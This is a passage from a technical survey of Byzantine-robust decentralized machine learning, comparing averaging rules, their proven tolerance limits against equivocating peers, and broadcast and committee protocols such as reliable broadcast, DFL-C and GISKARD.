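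ClippedGossip with its proven radius also has ρ = 4, so the new analysis gives it a much stronger guarantee than the original proof did. No rule with a fixed radius satisfies the condition for any ρ, because as honest models get closer to each other, the influence that a fixed radius allows attackers grows relative to the remaining disagreement.

The next table compares the guarantees on two graphs. One is a complete graph with 100 honest peers. The other, on which Gaucher and colleagues tested the spectral attack, has two groups of 13 honest peers and μ2 = 16. IOS is a filter by Wu and colleagues that repeatedly discards the most extreme model. The numbers follow from the conditions in the second column.

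| Rule | Guarantee | Byzantine neighbors allowed, complete graph | Byzantine neighbors allowed, two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOS, with h honest peers | 8b√h ≤ μ2 | 1 | 0 |
| ClippedGossip, original proof | b < γ²/32, weights adding up to 1 | 3 | 0 |
| ClippedGossip, 2025 analysis | 8b < μ2 | 12 | 1 |
| Geometric trimming | 8b < μ2 | 12 | 1 |
| CS+ | 4b < μ2 | 24 | 3 |
| Upper limit for any rule | 2b < μ2 | 49 | 7 |

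On a complete graph, CS+ tolerates just under one fifth Byzantine peers, and geometric trimming tolerates just under one ninth. The upper limit is one third. The earlier version of CS+ in the 2024 paper also reached one fifth on a complete graph, but its condition was stricter by a factor of γ on sparser graphs. Both ClippedGossip rows assume the clipping radius that no peer can compute.

These are sufficient conditions, and they are still hard to meet on sparse graphs. For the torus with a gap of 0.131, the CS+ condition allows a Byzantine weight of about 3.3%, which is 60 times more than the original ClippedGossip proof allows but less than the weight of one neighbor.

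A peer also has to choose b in advance. Gaucher and colleagues point out that choosing too high a value preserves the guarantee but makes averaging less effective, even when there are no attackers. If 2b exceeds the number of neighbors, the peer ignores all of them.

Byzantine peers could also stall their neighbors by sending nothing. Gaucher and colleagues suggest that a peer stop waiting once the missing messages have a total weight of at most b. Some of those messages may be honest but late. Allowing for this doubles ρ in the simplest version of the proof, so CS+ requires 8b < μ2, and the share of Byzantine peers it tolerates on a complete graph drops from a fifth to a ninth.

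### Why no rule can guarantee more

The proof of the upper limit uses three fully connected clusters of m peers each. Each peer also has links to k peers in each of the other two clusters. One cluster is entirely Byzantine, but the honest peers don't know which. Each honest peer has b = k Byzantine neighbors, and μ2 for the honest graph is 2k, so 2b = μ2.

Suppose every peer in the first cluster holds x, the second cluster also reports x, and the third reports y. If the third cluster is Byzantine, all honest peers already agree and D is zero. A rule that guarantees progress must keep D at zero, so the first cluster has to stay at x. But the second cluster could be the Byzantine one instead. The first cluster would receive the same messages, so it would still stay at x.

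Suppose the first cluster holds x, the second holds y, and the third is Byzantine, reporting x to the first and y to the second. Each honest cluster receives its own value from one of the other clusters and a different value from the other, so neither ever changes its value. The earlier example of two honest peers at 0 and 10 with one Byzantine neighbor is the smallest case, with m = k = 1.

Unlike the two-worlds argument, this one depends on equivocation. If the third cluster had to report the same value to everyone, it could not agree with both honest clusters.

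The attack works whatever the size of the honest clusters, because links within a cluster only help its members agree with each other. With m = 1,000 and k = 1, a third of all peers in the network are Byzantine, but each honest peer has 1,000 honest neighbors and only one Byzantine neighbor.

The number of model parameters makes no difference either, because the framework requires only that the average squared distance from the honest mean shrink. A stricter goal from distributed computing is for honest peers to end up inside the region spanned by their starting values. Gaucher and colleagues recall that iterative methods can't achieve this with fewer than (d + 2)f + 1 peers, where d is the number of parameters and f the number of Byzantine peers. A model with a million parameters would need more than a million peers to tolerate one attacker.

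### Graphs beyond the limit

The limit applies to guarantees that depend only on μ2 and b. If 2b ≥ μ2, there is a graph with those values on which every rule fails, but a rule may still work on another graph with the same values. Gaucher and colleagues note that a guarantee based on other graph properties could cover more attackers in particular cases.

He and colleagues tested ten honest peers with dissimilar data, arranged in a dumbbell of two clusters joined by a link. Two Byzantine peers used the dissensus attack, but neither was attached to that link. Twice the Byzantine weight was roughly 0.33, while μ2 was only about 0.04. The geometric median and the trimmed mean discarded the models that crossed the link, but ClippedGossip helped the two clusters reach agreement. The test shows that agreement is possible beyond the limit, but it doesn't establish a guarantee because it covered only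 one attack on one arrangement.

In the dumbbell with ten peers at 0 and ten at 1, the two clusters never agree if the peers connecting them must each tolerate one Byzantine neighbor, even if everyone is honest. A connecting peer has nine neighbors that agree with it and one that doesn't. It can't rule out that all honest peers already agree and the exception is an attacker, so it has to ignore the exception. CS+ does this by setting the radius to zero.

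With a fixed radius of 1, ClippedGossip kept the clusters in contact in the attack-free dumbbell test. But a fixed radius would also let a Byzantine neighbor in the same position pull the connecting peer a little further every round, indefinitely. On such a graph, no rule can accept updates from a lone honest neighbor and also block a lone attacker in its place. He et al. recommend adding random links, which makes the clusters less dependent on a single connection.

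### Agreeing on the wrong value

Within their limits, these rules make the consensus distance shrink toward zero, but the peers may agree on a value other than their original mean. Let u = 2ρb/μ2, the share of the rule's limit that the attackers use up. For repeated averaging without training, Gaucher and colleagues prove that the squared distance between the final value and the original mean is at most

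4u D / (γ(1 − u)²)

In this formula, D is the starting consensus distance, and γ is μ2 divided by the largest eigenvalue. With γ = 0.1 and u = 0.5, the limit is 80D, so honest peers that start at a typical distance of 1 from their mean could agree on a value almost 9 away from that mean. This worst case occurs because each round can add a small shift, and sparse graphs need many rounds.

Some of the shift comes from the defense, as it did with the median on the line A–B–C, because neighbors with different radii change each other's values by different amounts. The 2024 paper by Gaucher and colleagues also studies a single radius for the whole network. This makes the changes equal, but the peers have to coordinate, and they may never reach a common value. Suppose one honest peer holds 1, the other honest peers hold 0, and the attackers report 0 on every link. If the attackers have more links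 than the peer holding 1 has honest neighbors, a safe radius has to be zero, so no honest peer changes its value.

During training, peers can average several times between gradient steps. With one round of averaging per step, the 2025 paper's bound on the remaining error is of order ζ²/γ² when u is well below 1, however few attackers there are. With roughly 1/(γ(1 − u)) rounds per step, ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound falls to order uζ²/γ. For γ = 0.1 and u = 0.5, that means about 20 times as many messages. The ClippedGossip bound also shrinks as the attackers' weight falls and needs only one round per step, but it holds only for far fewer attackers.

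### Nearest-neighbor averaging, IOS and remove-then-clip

In Farhadkhani and colleagues' nearest-neighbor averaging, each peer drops the models farthest from its own and averages the rest. The original analysis covers only complete graphs. Gaucher and colleagues show that the rule is the same as geometric trimming on these graphs, so their guarantee extends the idea to sparse graphs.

IOS has a guarantee for sparse graphs and needs no hidden information, but the guarantee weakens as the network grows. On a complete graph, the tolerated share of Byzantine peers falls with the square root of the number of honest peers. This decline may be due more to the proof than to the rule itself.

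Yang and Ghaderi (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via Remove-then-Clip Aggregation*, try to fix the ClippedGossip radius. Each peer first removes the neighbors whose models are furthest from its own, up to a total weight of b. It then computes the ClippedGossip radius from the remaining neighbors, as if they were the honest ones, and clips their differences from its own model to that radius. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of neighbors, whereas Krum's grows with the square of that number.

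Yang and Ghaderi limit the squared error to 10b times the largest squared distance to an honest neighbor. For ClippedGossip, the limit is 4b times the weighted sum of those squared distances, and this sum is never larger than the largest squared distance and usually much smaller. They attribute the difference to the inaccessible radius. They still prove that training converges to a remaining error of the same order, bζ²/γ², if b is at most a constant times γ².

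The clipping step has a limited effect. If all weights are equal and b equals the weight of one neighbor, the radius is at least as long as the longest remaining difference, so nothing is clipped and the rule becomes geometric trimming. If b equals the weight of several neighbors, clipping affects only differences much longer than most of the others.

In this example, a peer holds 0, its three honest neighbors hold 2, 4 and 6, it has one Byzantine neighbor, and all five weights are 1/5. If the Byzantine neighbor returned the peer's own model, plain averaging would move the peer to 2.4. The table compares where each rule moves the peer when the attacker sends a crude message (−100) or one just inside the cutoff for trimming (−5.9), with b = 1/5 and η = 1.

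| Rule | Attacker sends −100 | Attacker sends −5.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −17.6 | 1.22 |
| ClippedGossip, proven radius | 0.90 | 1.22 |
| ClippedGossip, adaptive radius | 1.07 | 1.06 |
| CS+ | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Geometric trimming | 2.40 | 0.02 |
| Remove-then-clip | 2.40 | 0.02 |

The two rules that remove neighbors work perfectly against the crude message. They are nearly useless against the careful one, because they discard the honest 6 and keep the attacker. CS+ loses half of the movement against both messages.

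### Tests of ClippedGossip and remove-then-clip

He and colleagues tested their theory on a four-peer averaging task, with two honest peers at 0 and two at 200. They varied the link weights to produce gaps (γ) of up to about 0.03 and Byzantine weights (b) from 0.05 to 0.5. ClippedGossip's final error rose almost in proportion to b/γ², which explained the error better than b or γ alone. A trimmed mean that accounts for the mixing weights did better than the ordinary trimmed mean and the median but worse than ClippedGossip.

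This is weaker support than it seems. ClippedGossip used the theoretical radius, which depends on information that real peers lack. The attack, at strength ε = 0.05, cancelled only 5% of the honest pull on the two middle peers, and plain gossip averaging would also have converged. The test therefore mostly penalizes rules that discard honest outliers. Every setting also exceeded the limit in the theorem's condition by a factor of more than a thousand, which suggests that the condition is much stricter than necessary, at least for weak attacks.

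With ClippedGossip, the attackers also failed to spoil the models in the ring test, where one honest peer had three Byzantine neighbors. For this test, He and colleagues set the radius to 0.1, a small value that keeps each peer close to training alone. The honest peers had similar data, so each could have learned the task alone. The result is therefore poor evidence that the peers cooperated.

Yang and Ghaderi tested remove-then-clip on random graphs of 30 peers, with a 50% chance of a link between each pair. They sorted the handwritten digits by label and divided them in order, so each peer had only a few kinds of digit. Besides dissensus, they used two attacks from federated learning. "A Little Is Enough" sends the average of the honest models minus a small multiple of their standard deviation. Their version of the other attack, inner product manipulation, uses the dissensus formula without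 dividing by the Byzantine weight, so it pushes in the same direction with less force. Each cell gives remove-then-clip's accuracy advantage in percentage points, first over ClippedGossip and then over the geometric median.

| Model and attackers | Inner product manipulation | A Little Is Enough | Dissensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, 5 Byzantine | 10 and 14 | 6 and 3 | 9 and 6 |
| Neural network, 5 Byzantine | 10 and 10 | 5 and 7 | 13 and 14 |
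| Neural network, 10 Byzantine | 26 and 22 | 4 and 7 | 35 and 26 |

The advantage is largest where the attackers push honest peers apart. But Yang and Ghaderi don't state the strength of these attacks or the radius they used for ClippedGossip. If the dissensus messages were large, remove-then-clip would have discarded them all, as it discards −100 in the example above. The rule worked against this attack, but it might not work against one adjusted to the rule's cutoff.

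### The 2025 comparison

Gaucher and colleagues did adjust the attacks to the rule being tested. In their tests, every Byzantine message is the recipient's own model plus a push, and the attackers search for the push length that causes the largest error for each recipient in each round. This removes the advantage that crude attacks give to trimming rules. The push follows one of four directions. Two are dissensus and Spectral Heterogeneity, and the other two come from federated learning. "A Little Is Enough" pushes along the standard deviation of the honest models, and "Fall of Empires" pushes against their average. These last two use the same direction for every recipient, so they are better suited to shifting the honest mean than to splitting the network.

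The main test used the graph with two groups of 13 honest peers, which is the honest part of the three-cluster network from the proof. The number of Byzantine neighbors per honest peer ranged from one to eleven, and the proof shows that no rule can guarantee progress on this graph with eight or more. The peers trained on handwritten digits and averaged once after each gradient step. In this test, ClippedGossip used an adaptive radius that included the division by b.

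The Spectral Heterogeneity attack disrupted geometric trimming and IOS, as well as ClippedGossip, more than dissensus did. CS+ was highly resilient. Gaucher and colleagues attribute the attack's success to the easy task, which leaves the connection between the groups as the main weakness. They conclude that their theory ranks the rules in the right order and that some, such as nearest-neighbor averaging, fail well before the upper limit.

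They ran the same comparison without training. Each peer held five numbers, the first of which started around 5 in one group and −5 in the other. The peers averaged for 100 rounds, with six repetitions for each setting. In another series, 20 honest peers formed random graphs of varying density, and each had four Byzantine neighbors. CS+ is guaranteed to work there only if μ2 is above 16. Even a complete graph of 20 peers has a μ2 of 20, so the guarantee doesn't cover most of the range tested.

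The ranking is credible because the attackers tuned every message to the averaging rule they faced. However, the tuning maximizes the error in a single round, which may not do the most harm over many rounds. Each training result also comes from one run, so small differences between rules mean little.

The test on CIFAR-10 photographs has a further problem, because the paper gives the number of Byzantine neighbors as one beside the results and as three in its list of settings. Sixteen honest peers formed two groups of eight, with each peer linked to six in the other group, and trained a larger network for 5,000 rounds. With μ2 = 12, the guarantees for both CS+ and geometric trimming cover one Byzantine neighbor but not three.

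## Can peers be made to send everyone the same model?

The upper limit for averaging rules comes from an attack in which Byzantine peers report one value to one honest cluster and a different value to another. That attack fails if every peer must receive the same model from a given sender. Protocols that enforce this have existed since the 1980s, and some training systems now use them or less demanding substitutes. When peers hold the same models and apply the same rule, they all end the round with the same result, so no dissensus attack can succeed. This approach requires far more communication than gossip averaging.

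### Reliable broadcast with four peers

Bracha's reliable broadcast, first published in 1984, is the standard protocol. If one honest peer accepts a message from a sender, every honest peer eventually accepts the same message. If the sender is honest, they all accept what it sent. The protocol works in asynchronous networks, where messages may take any amount of time but do arrive, and it tolerates f Byzantine peers among n if n is more than 3f. Decentralized Thoughts' *Living with Asynchrony* (2020) presents a version with these steps:

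1. **Send.** The sender sends its model to every peer.
2. **Echo.** Each peer forwards the first version it receives to everyone. It echoes only once.
3. **Ready.** A peer that has n − f echoes of one version tells everyone it is ready to accept that version. It also does this after f + 1 peers have told it they are ready, since at least one of them must be honest.
4. **Accept.** A peer accepts a version once it has n − f ready messages for it.

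Suppose A, B and C are honest and Z is Byzantine, so n is 4 and f is 1. A peer becomes ready after three echoes or two ready messages, and accepts after three ready messages, counting its own in each case. Z sends model u to A and B, and model v to C. A and B echo u, while C echoes v. Even if Z also echoes v, v gets only two echoes, so no honest peer becomes ready for v.

Z can still decide whether the other peers accept u. If it echoes u to nobody, no peer has three echoes and nobody accepts anything. If it echoes u only to A, A sends a ready message. If Z then sends B a ready message too, B has two and sends its own. C now has ready messages from A and B, so it also sends one, and all three accept u, even though Z sent v to C.

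Two versions can't both pass the echo step, because that would take six echoes and there can be at most five: one from each of the three honest peers and two from Z, which can echo both versions. If one honest peer accepts u, the others will too. At least two of the three ready messages it received came from honest peers, who send them to everyone, and two are enough to make every honest peer send its own.

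With three peers, one of them Byzantine, counting echoes no longer guarantees agreement. A peer would need two echoes to accept a version, so two versions would need four. The two honest peers can supply one each, and Z can supply the other two by echoing both versions. Reliable broadcast therefore can't protect the honest peers at 0 and 10 in the earlier three-peer example.

It does help in the earlier example with honest peers at 0, 2, 8 and 10, where a fifth peer sent 2 to the lower pair and 8 to the upper pair. Each version needs four echoes and gets at most three, so the honest peers accept neither. They can then take the median of their own four values, and all get 5.

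But the other peers first have to agree to leave the fifth peer out. They can't tell a broadcast that will never finish from one that is slow, and one peer may accept a model before another does. If each peer averages whatever it has accepted by some deadline, the peers may average different sets of models. Training systems need a further agreement step to prevent this.

### What signatures add

Echoes stop peers from accepting conflicting models, but they don't show who is at fault. In the four-peer example, Z can claim that it sent u to everyone and that C is lying. Digital signatures settle the dispute because they let anyone check who sent a message and that nobody has altered it since. If Z signed two different models for the same round, anyone who holds both can prove to others that Z equivocated.

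Clement, Junqueira and colleagues (2012), in *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation*, call this property transferable authentication. They ask how many peers an asynchronous network needs to tolerate f Byzantine ones, depending on whether it has signatures and whether something prevents equivocation. A small piece of trusted hardware in each machine could prevent it by numbering every outgoing message and never reusing a number.

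| Can Byzantine peers equivocate? | Signatures? | Fewest peers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 3f + 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 3f + 1 |
| No | No | 3f + 1 |
| No | Yes | 2f + 1 |

Signatures alone don't lower the requirement because the proof can come too late. Suppose Z signs u for B and v for C, and the messages between B and C are slow. B can't wait for C, since C might be a Byzantine peer that will never answer. So B accepts u, and C accepts v for the same reason. When their messages arrive, they can prove that Z equivocated, but in training they would already have averaged the two models.

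Preventing equivocation doesn't help on its own either, because a Byzantine peer can lie about what someone else sent. Suppose A is honest and sends everyone u, but its message to C is slow. B is Byzantine and behaves toward C exactly as it would if A had sent v. Without a signature to check, C accepts v.

Earlier designs with trusted hardware needed only 2f + 1 machines, and their designers attributed this to the ban on equivocation. Clement and colleagues show that the signatures were equally necessary. They also give a general method for making a protocol that tolerates crashes tolerate Byzantine peers, without adding peers. Each message carries the signed history that led to it, and the recipient replays that history to check the message. They concede that this is impractical. In model training, the method would also fail to check a peer's training data, because it accepts outside inputs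 as valid.

These limits apply to asynchronous networks. If messages arrive within a known time, a peer can wait for everyone's reports before accepting anything, and a missing report is evidence that its sender is faulty. *Amortized Asynchronous Byzantine Reliable Broadcast with Optimal Resilience* (Hu, Yang and Li, 2026) lists synchronous protocols that work when just under half of the peers are Byzantine. Khan and colleagues' thresholds for local broadcast, which need no signatures, also assume a synchronous network.

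### Committing to a gradient before sending it

*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) describes a protocol for volunteers who pool their computers to train one large model on public data. The peers share a single model and average their gradients. To avoid sending every gradient to everyone, each peer cuts its gradient into n parts, and peer j combines everyone's part j.

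At the start of a round, each peer computes a gradient on a batch of data determined by a public random seed. It splits the gradient into one part per peer and broadcasts a hash of each part. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, 32 bytes with the common SHA-256 method, and finding two files with the same hash is practically impossible. After broadcasting the hashes, the peer sends part j to peer j, which checks it against the hash. Peer j combines the parts it receives with a clipping rule, broadcasts a hash of the result and sends the result to everyone.

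A Byzantine peer could try to split the group at this last step by sending different results to different peers. At most one result can match a given hash, so the peer would also have to broadcast two hashes. Peers sign their broadcasts and relay those of others, so both hashes eventually reach everyone. The protocol bans any peer that broadcasts contradictory messages.

Hashes also let peers prove other kinds of cheating. In each round, randomly chosen validators recompute other peers' gradients. If a validator reports a mismatch, everyone repeats the calculation and bans either the cheater or the false accuser. To check the combined parts, the peers draw a random direction after all hashes are fixed, and each broadcasts one number per part. The numbers for each part add up to zero if the peer responsible combined it correctly.

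A peer that fails to send a message leaves no proof, so Gorbunov and colleagues instead let any peer remove another by leaving too. Each such removal eliminates at least one attacker and at most one honest peer. If seven of 16 peers are Byzantine and one of them uses this rule against an honest peer, six of the remaining 14 are Byzantine, and the Byzantine share falls from 43.8% to 42.9%.

They tested the protocol on CIFAR-10 photographs with exactly that share of Byzantine peers, seven of 16. The attackers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked in every step. The honest peers usually banned them all within 150 steps, and accuracy recovered. One validator per step was enough against every attack except "A Little Is Enough", which required two, or an eighth of the group's computing power. Without attackers, the stricter of two clipping settings lowered accuracy by 0.6%. All the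 attacks used false gradients rather than contradictory broadcasts, so the experiments don't test the ban on equivocation.

The protocol tolerates just under half of its peers being Byzantine, and it relies on message deadlines. It also requires public data, because peers can't recompute a gradient from data they don't have. This requirement rules out hospitals or banks with private records, and it removes the differences between peers' data that make honest outliers hard to tell from attackers.

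### Agreeing on one set of updates

In DFL-C, a 2026 system by Li and colleagues, all peers start a round from the same model, train it on their own private data and send out their updates by reliable broadcast. They then vote on which updates to include. This procedure, called asynchronous common subset agreement, gives every honest peer the same set of at least n − f updates. Each peer applies the same deterministic rule to that set and should therefore get the same new model.

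The rule is a weighted sum whose weights depend on trust scores. A peer's score rises if its update is close to most of the others and changes little from round to round. A peer that misses the common set loses trust gradually, since it may just be slow. A peer caught equivocating gets a score of zero. Li and colleagues describe this as permanent exclusion, but their formula counts only accusations from a fixed number of past rounds, so a peer could return once the accusations against it are older than that.

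The argument that all models stay identical also has a gap. The proof sketch shows that honest peers use the same set of updates, but they must also use the same trust scores. If evidence of equivocation reached some peers a round later than others, the peers could weight the same updates differently, so they would also have to agree on the accusations.

Li and colleagues ran DFL-C with four to 13 peers. Under an equivocation attack, in which Byzantine peers proposed arbitrarily different updates to different peers, DFL-C came close to the accuracy of training with a server, as did a version with the same agreement procedure but no trust scores. This is direct evidence that agreeing on a common set of updates removes the threat, though sending arbitrary conflicting updates is a cruder attack than a dissensus attack.

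They also compared DFL-C with BALANCE, the rule under which a peer accepts only models close to its own. The next table gives the accuracy of a small neural network trained by ten peers, where the Byzantine peers trained on wrong labels. BALANCE leaves each peer with its own model, so its columns show the average accuracy across peers, with the range from worst to best in parentheses.

| Data | DFL-C, no attack | DFL-C, wrong labels | BALANCE, no attack | BALANCE, wrong labels |
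|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, similar | 89% | 89% | 86% (81–89%) | 82% (75–87%) |
| Fashion-MNIST, strongly skewed | 69% | 68% | 63% (47–74%) | 55% (35–69%) |
| CIFAR-10, similar | 57% | 56% | 55% (49–58%) | 51% (43–56%) |
| CIFAR-10, strongly skewed | 48% | 46% | 43% (29–51%) | 36% (19–48%) |

Under the attack on strongly skewed Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), every DFL-C peer ended up with a model about as good as the best BALANCE peer's. The worst BALANCE peer's model reached only 35% accuracy.

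However, the two systems used different networks. A DFL-C peer could use updates from the whole group, while a BALANCE peer received them from only five neighbors, at most one of them Byzantine. With skewed data, five neighbors may have few examples of some classes. Most of the spread among BALANCE peers existed before any attack: it was 27 points on skewed Fashion-MNIST, compared with 34 under attack. Peers that train on wrong labels also send everyone the same bad update. The table therefore shows the advantage of sharing updates with the whole group but provides little evidence about equivocation. Running BALANCE on a complete graph would have separated the two effects.

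Agreement took tens of milliseconds for the small network, which has about 60,000 parameters, and from seconds to tens of seconds for the larger networks. Li and colleagues call this minimal compared with training time, which is true on their Raspberry Pi computers, where a round of training took one to four hours. On their graphics processors, a round took three to ten seconds, so agreeing on a large model could take longer than training it. Li and colleagues regard the system as practical mainly for small groups.

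### Finding conflicts in the gossip history

A peer can also keep sending its model only to neighbors and publish a signed record of what it sent. Taherpour and Wang (2026) built such a system in *Secure Decentralized Federated Learning via Gossip and Virtual Voting*. Each epoch (a full round of training and averaging) has many short steps. In every step, each peer signs a certificate containing a hash of its previous one. A peer's first certificate in an epoch also identifies its model by a hash. When a neighbor accepts a model, both sides sign a record of the transfer. All of these records go to a subset of peers called full nodes, which made up 40% of the network in most tests.

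The full nodes assemble the records into one graph of who received which model and when. Each full node can then use the graph to calculate how every peer would vote on whether a model has spread widely enough, without anyone sending a vote, a method called virtual voting. The full nodes then exchange short signed confirmations, and a model becomes eligible for averaging once more than two thirds of them confirm it.

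If a peer signs two different starting models for the same epoch, the full nodes see both records and exclude both models. Neighbors check each model against its hash, so the peer can't substitute another one without being detected. The full nodes can detect a conflict that no single neighbor could, without receiving the models themselves.

This ensures that all copies of an eligible model are the same, but peers may still average different sets of models. Each peer uses the eligible models it has received, and it can discard some after testing them on its own data. Honest peers' models can therefore still differ, and how much they differ depends on how well models spread through the network.

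Models have to spread widely, because an epoch ends only when more than two thirds of the peers each hold eligible models from more than two thirds of the peers. With 100 peers, at least 67 must each receive 66 models, which takes more than 4,400 transfers. Ordinary gossip on the same graph, where each peer has about 12 neighbors, takes about 1,200.

In a test with 50 peers and a target of 15% Byzantine, Taherpour and Wang report 98.4% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 95.4% for gossip without these checks. Their attackers sent updates that were too large, pointed in the wrong direction or contained a backdoor, while lazy peers resubmitted old ones. The listed attacks don't include equivocation, so the case that this design stops it rests on reasoning rather than on these results. That reasoning holds only if fewer than a third of the full nodes, and fewer than a third of all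 peers, are Byzantine.

### The cost of identical messages

In reliable broadcast, the sender sends its message to every other peer, then every peer echoes it to all the others and later sends them a ready message. With ten peers, one broadcast takes 9 + 90 + 90 = 189 messages. With 100 peers it takes 19,899, and if all 100 broadcast a model in each round, the total is about two million. Hu and colleagues cite a proof by Dolev and Reischuk that the number of messages any deterministic protocol needs in the worst case grows with the square of the number of peers.

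The size of the messages is easier to reduce. If every echo contains the whole model, one broadcast among ten peers sends it 99 times, even if the ready messages carry only a hash. Erasure coding avoids most of this repetition. The sender encodes the model into fragments, any few of which are enough to rebuild it, and each peer echoes only its own. With the settings in *Simple-IT* (2026), ten peers, up to three of them Byzantine, can rebuild the model from any four fragments. *Byzantine Reliable Broadcast with Low Communication and Time Complexity* (2024) reduces the traffic to two copies of the model per peer, plus a part that doesn't depend on the model's size.

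| Method, ten peers, one sender | Copies of the model sent |
|---|---|
| Direct sending, no protection | 9 |
| Reliable broadcast of the full model | 99 |
| Erasure coding, any four of ten fragments | About 25 |
| The 2024 protocol | About 20 |
| Reliable broadcast of a hash, model sent directly | 9, plus any repeat requests |

Broadcasting only a hash appears to require sending by far the least data, since 189 hashes total about 6 kilobytes. It prevents a peer from passing off two models as one, but a Byzantine peer can still broadcast a valid hash and send the matching model to only some of its neighbors, leaving the others with the hash but not the model. One remedy is for peers to echo a hash only after they receive the matching model. An accepted hash then implies that at least f + 1 honest peers have the model and can supply it to the rest.

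Erasure coding has no such problem, but it takes computing time. Hu and colleagues argue that many practical implementations avoid it because encoding and checking slow them down too much. *Simple-IT* acknowledges the extra processing but still favors coding for long messages, because it spreads the sender's load across the group.

With all of these methods, every peer still receives every other peer's model. A ResNet-50, the largest network in the DFL-C tests, takes up about 100 megabytes. In a group of 1,000, each peer would receive at least 100 gigabytes per round, compared with 1 gigabyte if it received models from only ten neighbors. The protocol of Gorbunov and colleagues avoids this because each peer handles only a thousandth of each other peer's gradient. Its hashes add up to a million per round, or 32 megabytes, whatever the size of the model. For a model with a billion parameters,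 that is less than 1% of the size of one gradient.

Bracha's protocol also assumes that every peer can reach every other directly, as *Practical Byzantine Reliable Broadcast on Partially Connected Networks* (2021) points out. On a sparse graph, messages have to pass through other peers, who may alter them, as in the earlier example of a ring. If messages are signed, a relay can drop one but cannot alter it undetected, so a single path of honest peers is enough to deliver it.

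Every threshold also depends on a count of peers, so the group needs to know who its members are. Otherwise an attacker can invent enough identities to exceed any threshold, much as the attacker in the two-worlds argument invented a cluster. Gorbunov and colleagues propose admitting newcomers only after they have computed enough honest gradients, so that a fake member would require as much computing power as a real one.

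With reliable broadcast, an asynchronous group can tolerate just under a third of its peers being Byzantine. On a complete graph, this is the same as the upper limit for averaging rules that let peers equivocate, though the best proven rule of that kind, CS+, reaches only a fifth. Reliable broadcast therefore doesn't raise the limit, but it gives exact agreement in each round instead of a disagreement that shrinks gradually.

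### Can small committees lower the cost?

A large group could choose a small committee at random to do the checking, but a small sample can contain too many Byzantine peers. If 30% of 1,000 peers are Byzantine, a random committee of 20 has about a 39% chance of being at least a third Byzantine. If 10% are, the chance is about 0.2%. Committees therefore work best when attackers are well below the usual limit, and Hu and colleagues list one such protocol that needs about 6f + 1 peers.

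Their own design keeps the usual limit of one third by using a new committee for each message and having each committee also confirm earlier messages. It assumes attackers can't control the order in which messages arrive. They prove that in a fully asynchronous network, small committees can't confirm broadcasts on their own and still tolerate just under a third of peers being attackers.

*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) arranges peers under a tree of committees that computes the median of each model parameter without revealing anyone's model. The root committee announces a trial value, and each peer answers 1 if its own value is no higher than this and 0 otherwise. The peers split their answers into encrypted shares, which the committees add up before passing the totals to the root. The root adds random noise to protect privacy and uses the noisy count to pick the next trial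 value. After about ten rounds, the search has narrowed the median to a small interval.

Every peer receives the same result, so conflicting models are no longer possible. A Byzantine peer can give contradictory answers for different trial values, but the committees reject any answer other than 0 or 1, so it can shift each count by at most one. The system tolerates just under a quarter of peers being Byzantine.

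The load on each peer grows slowly with the size of the group. Touat and colleagues calculate that when 10% of peers are Byzantine, going from 1,000 peers to a million increases the heaviest load on any peer only about fivefold, compared with about 572-fold with a single committee. But that load is already 392 gigabytes at 1,000 peers and reaches 1.99 terabytes at a million, just to compute the median of one number per peer. The load is proportional to the number of parameters, so the 60,000-parameter network from the DFL-C tests would require more than 20 petabytes per peer in each training round.

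Most of this overhead comes from secrecy, since the committees compute on encrypted shares and generate the noise jointly. The figures don't show that committees add too much overhead for reliable broadcast in general. *Giskard* itself scales well, but its overhead is still too high for training even a small neural network. Touat and colleagues ran their accuracy tests on an unencrypted simulation.

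### A poisoned model that everyone receives

A Byzantine peer can train a harmful model, sign it and send the same copy to everyone. Every echo and hash will match, and the honest peers will all accept it. With plain averaging on a complete graph, one such message is enough to override every honest peer's state.

In Li and colleagues' tests, the version of DFL-C without trust scores withstood equivocation about as well as the full system, but it did clearly worse when Byzantine peers trained on wrong labels. Agreement can even raise the attackers' share of the updates. With ten peers, three of them Byzantine, the common set may contain only seven updates, because honest peers can't wait for the slowest. If the three missing updates are all honest, the attackers supply three of seven, or 43%, instead of 30%, and any rule the peers apply to the set has to tolerate that larger share.

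However, the rule's task is easier than on a sparse graph because all honest peers compute the same output. The rule's errors therefore can't make their models diverge, and guarantees developed for training with a server apply again. The remaining weakness is that an honest peer with unusual data looks like an attacker, which has always been a problem for these rules.

Simulations by Touat and colleagues show how serious this can be even when every peer gets the same result. They trained 100 peers, 25 of them Byzantine, on handwritten digits, with an attack that pushes against the honest average. When the honest peers had similar data, *Giskard*'s median reached 97% accuracy. When about half of the peers got at least three quarters of their data from a single digit, the median reached 18% and the trimmed mean 47%. A more elaborate filter, which reduces the weight of updates that stand out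 in the overall pattern of variation, still reached 97% on this uneven data. *Giskard* can't use that filter because computing it on encrypted shares would take too many resources, but peers that see each other's unencrypted updates, as in DFL-C, could use it.

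## Can peers tolerate conflicting messages without preventing them?

Honest peers can train together even when Byzantine peers send conflicting models, as long as each exchange pulls the honest models together more than the conflicting messages push them apart. Peers can repeat the exchange several times between gradient steps, or choose new partners every round so that attackers have no permanent weak point in the graph to exploit.

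### Averaging agreement

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)*, reduce the first approach to a problem they call averaging agreement. Each honest peer starts with a list of numbers, such as a gradient or a model. Let Δ be the diameter of these lists, which is the largest distance between any two of them. For any number N that the peers choose, a solution has to meet two requirements:

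- The diameter of the honest outputs is at most Δ/2^N.
- The mean of the honest outputs is at most CΔ from the mean of the honest inputs.

Either requirement alone is trivial, since peers could satisfy the first by all returning zero and the second by all keeping what they had. The constant C must be the same for every N, so that peers can get as close to each other as they like without the mean drifting further and further.

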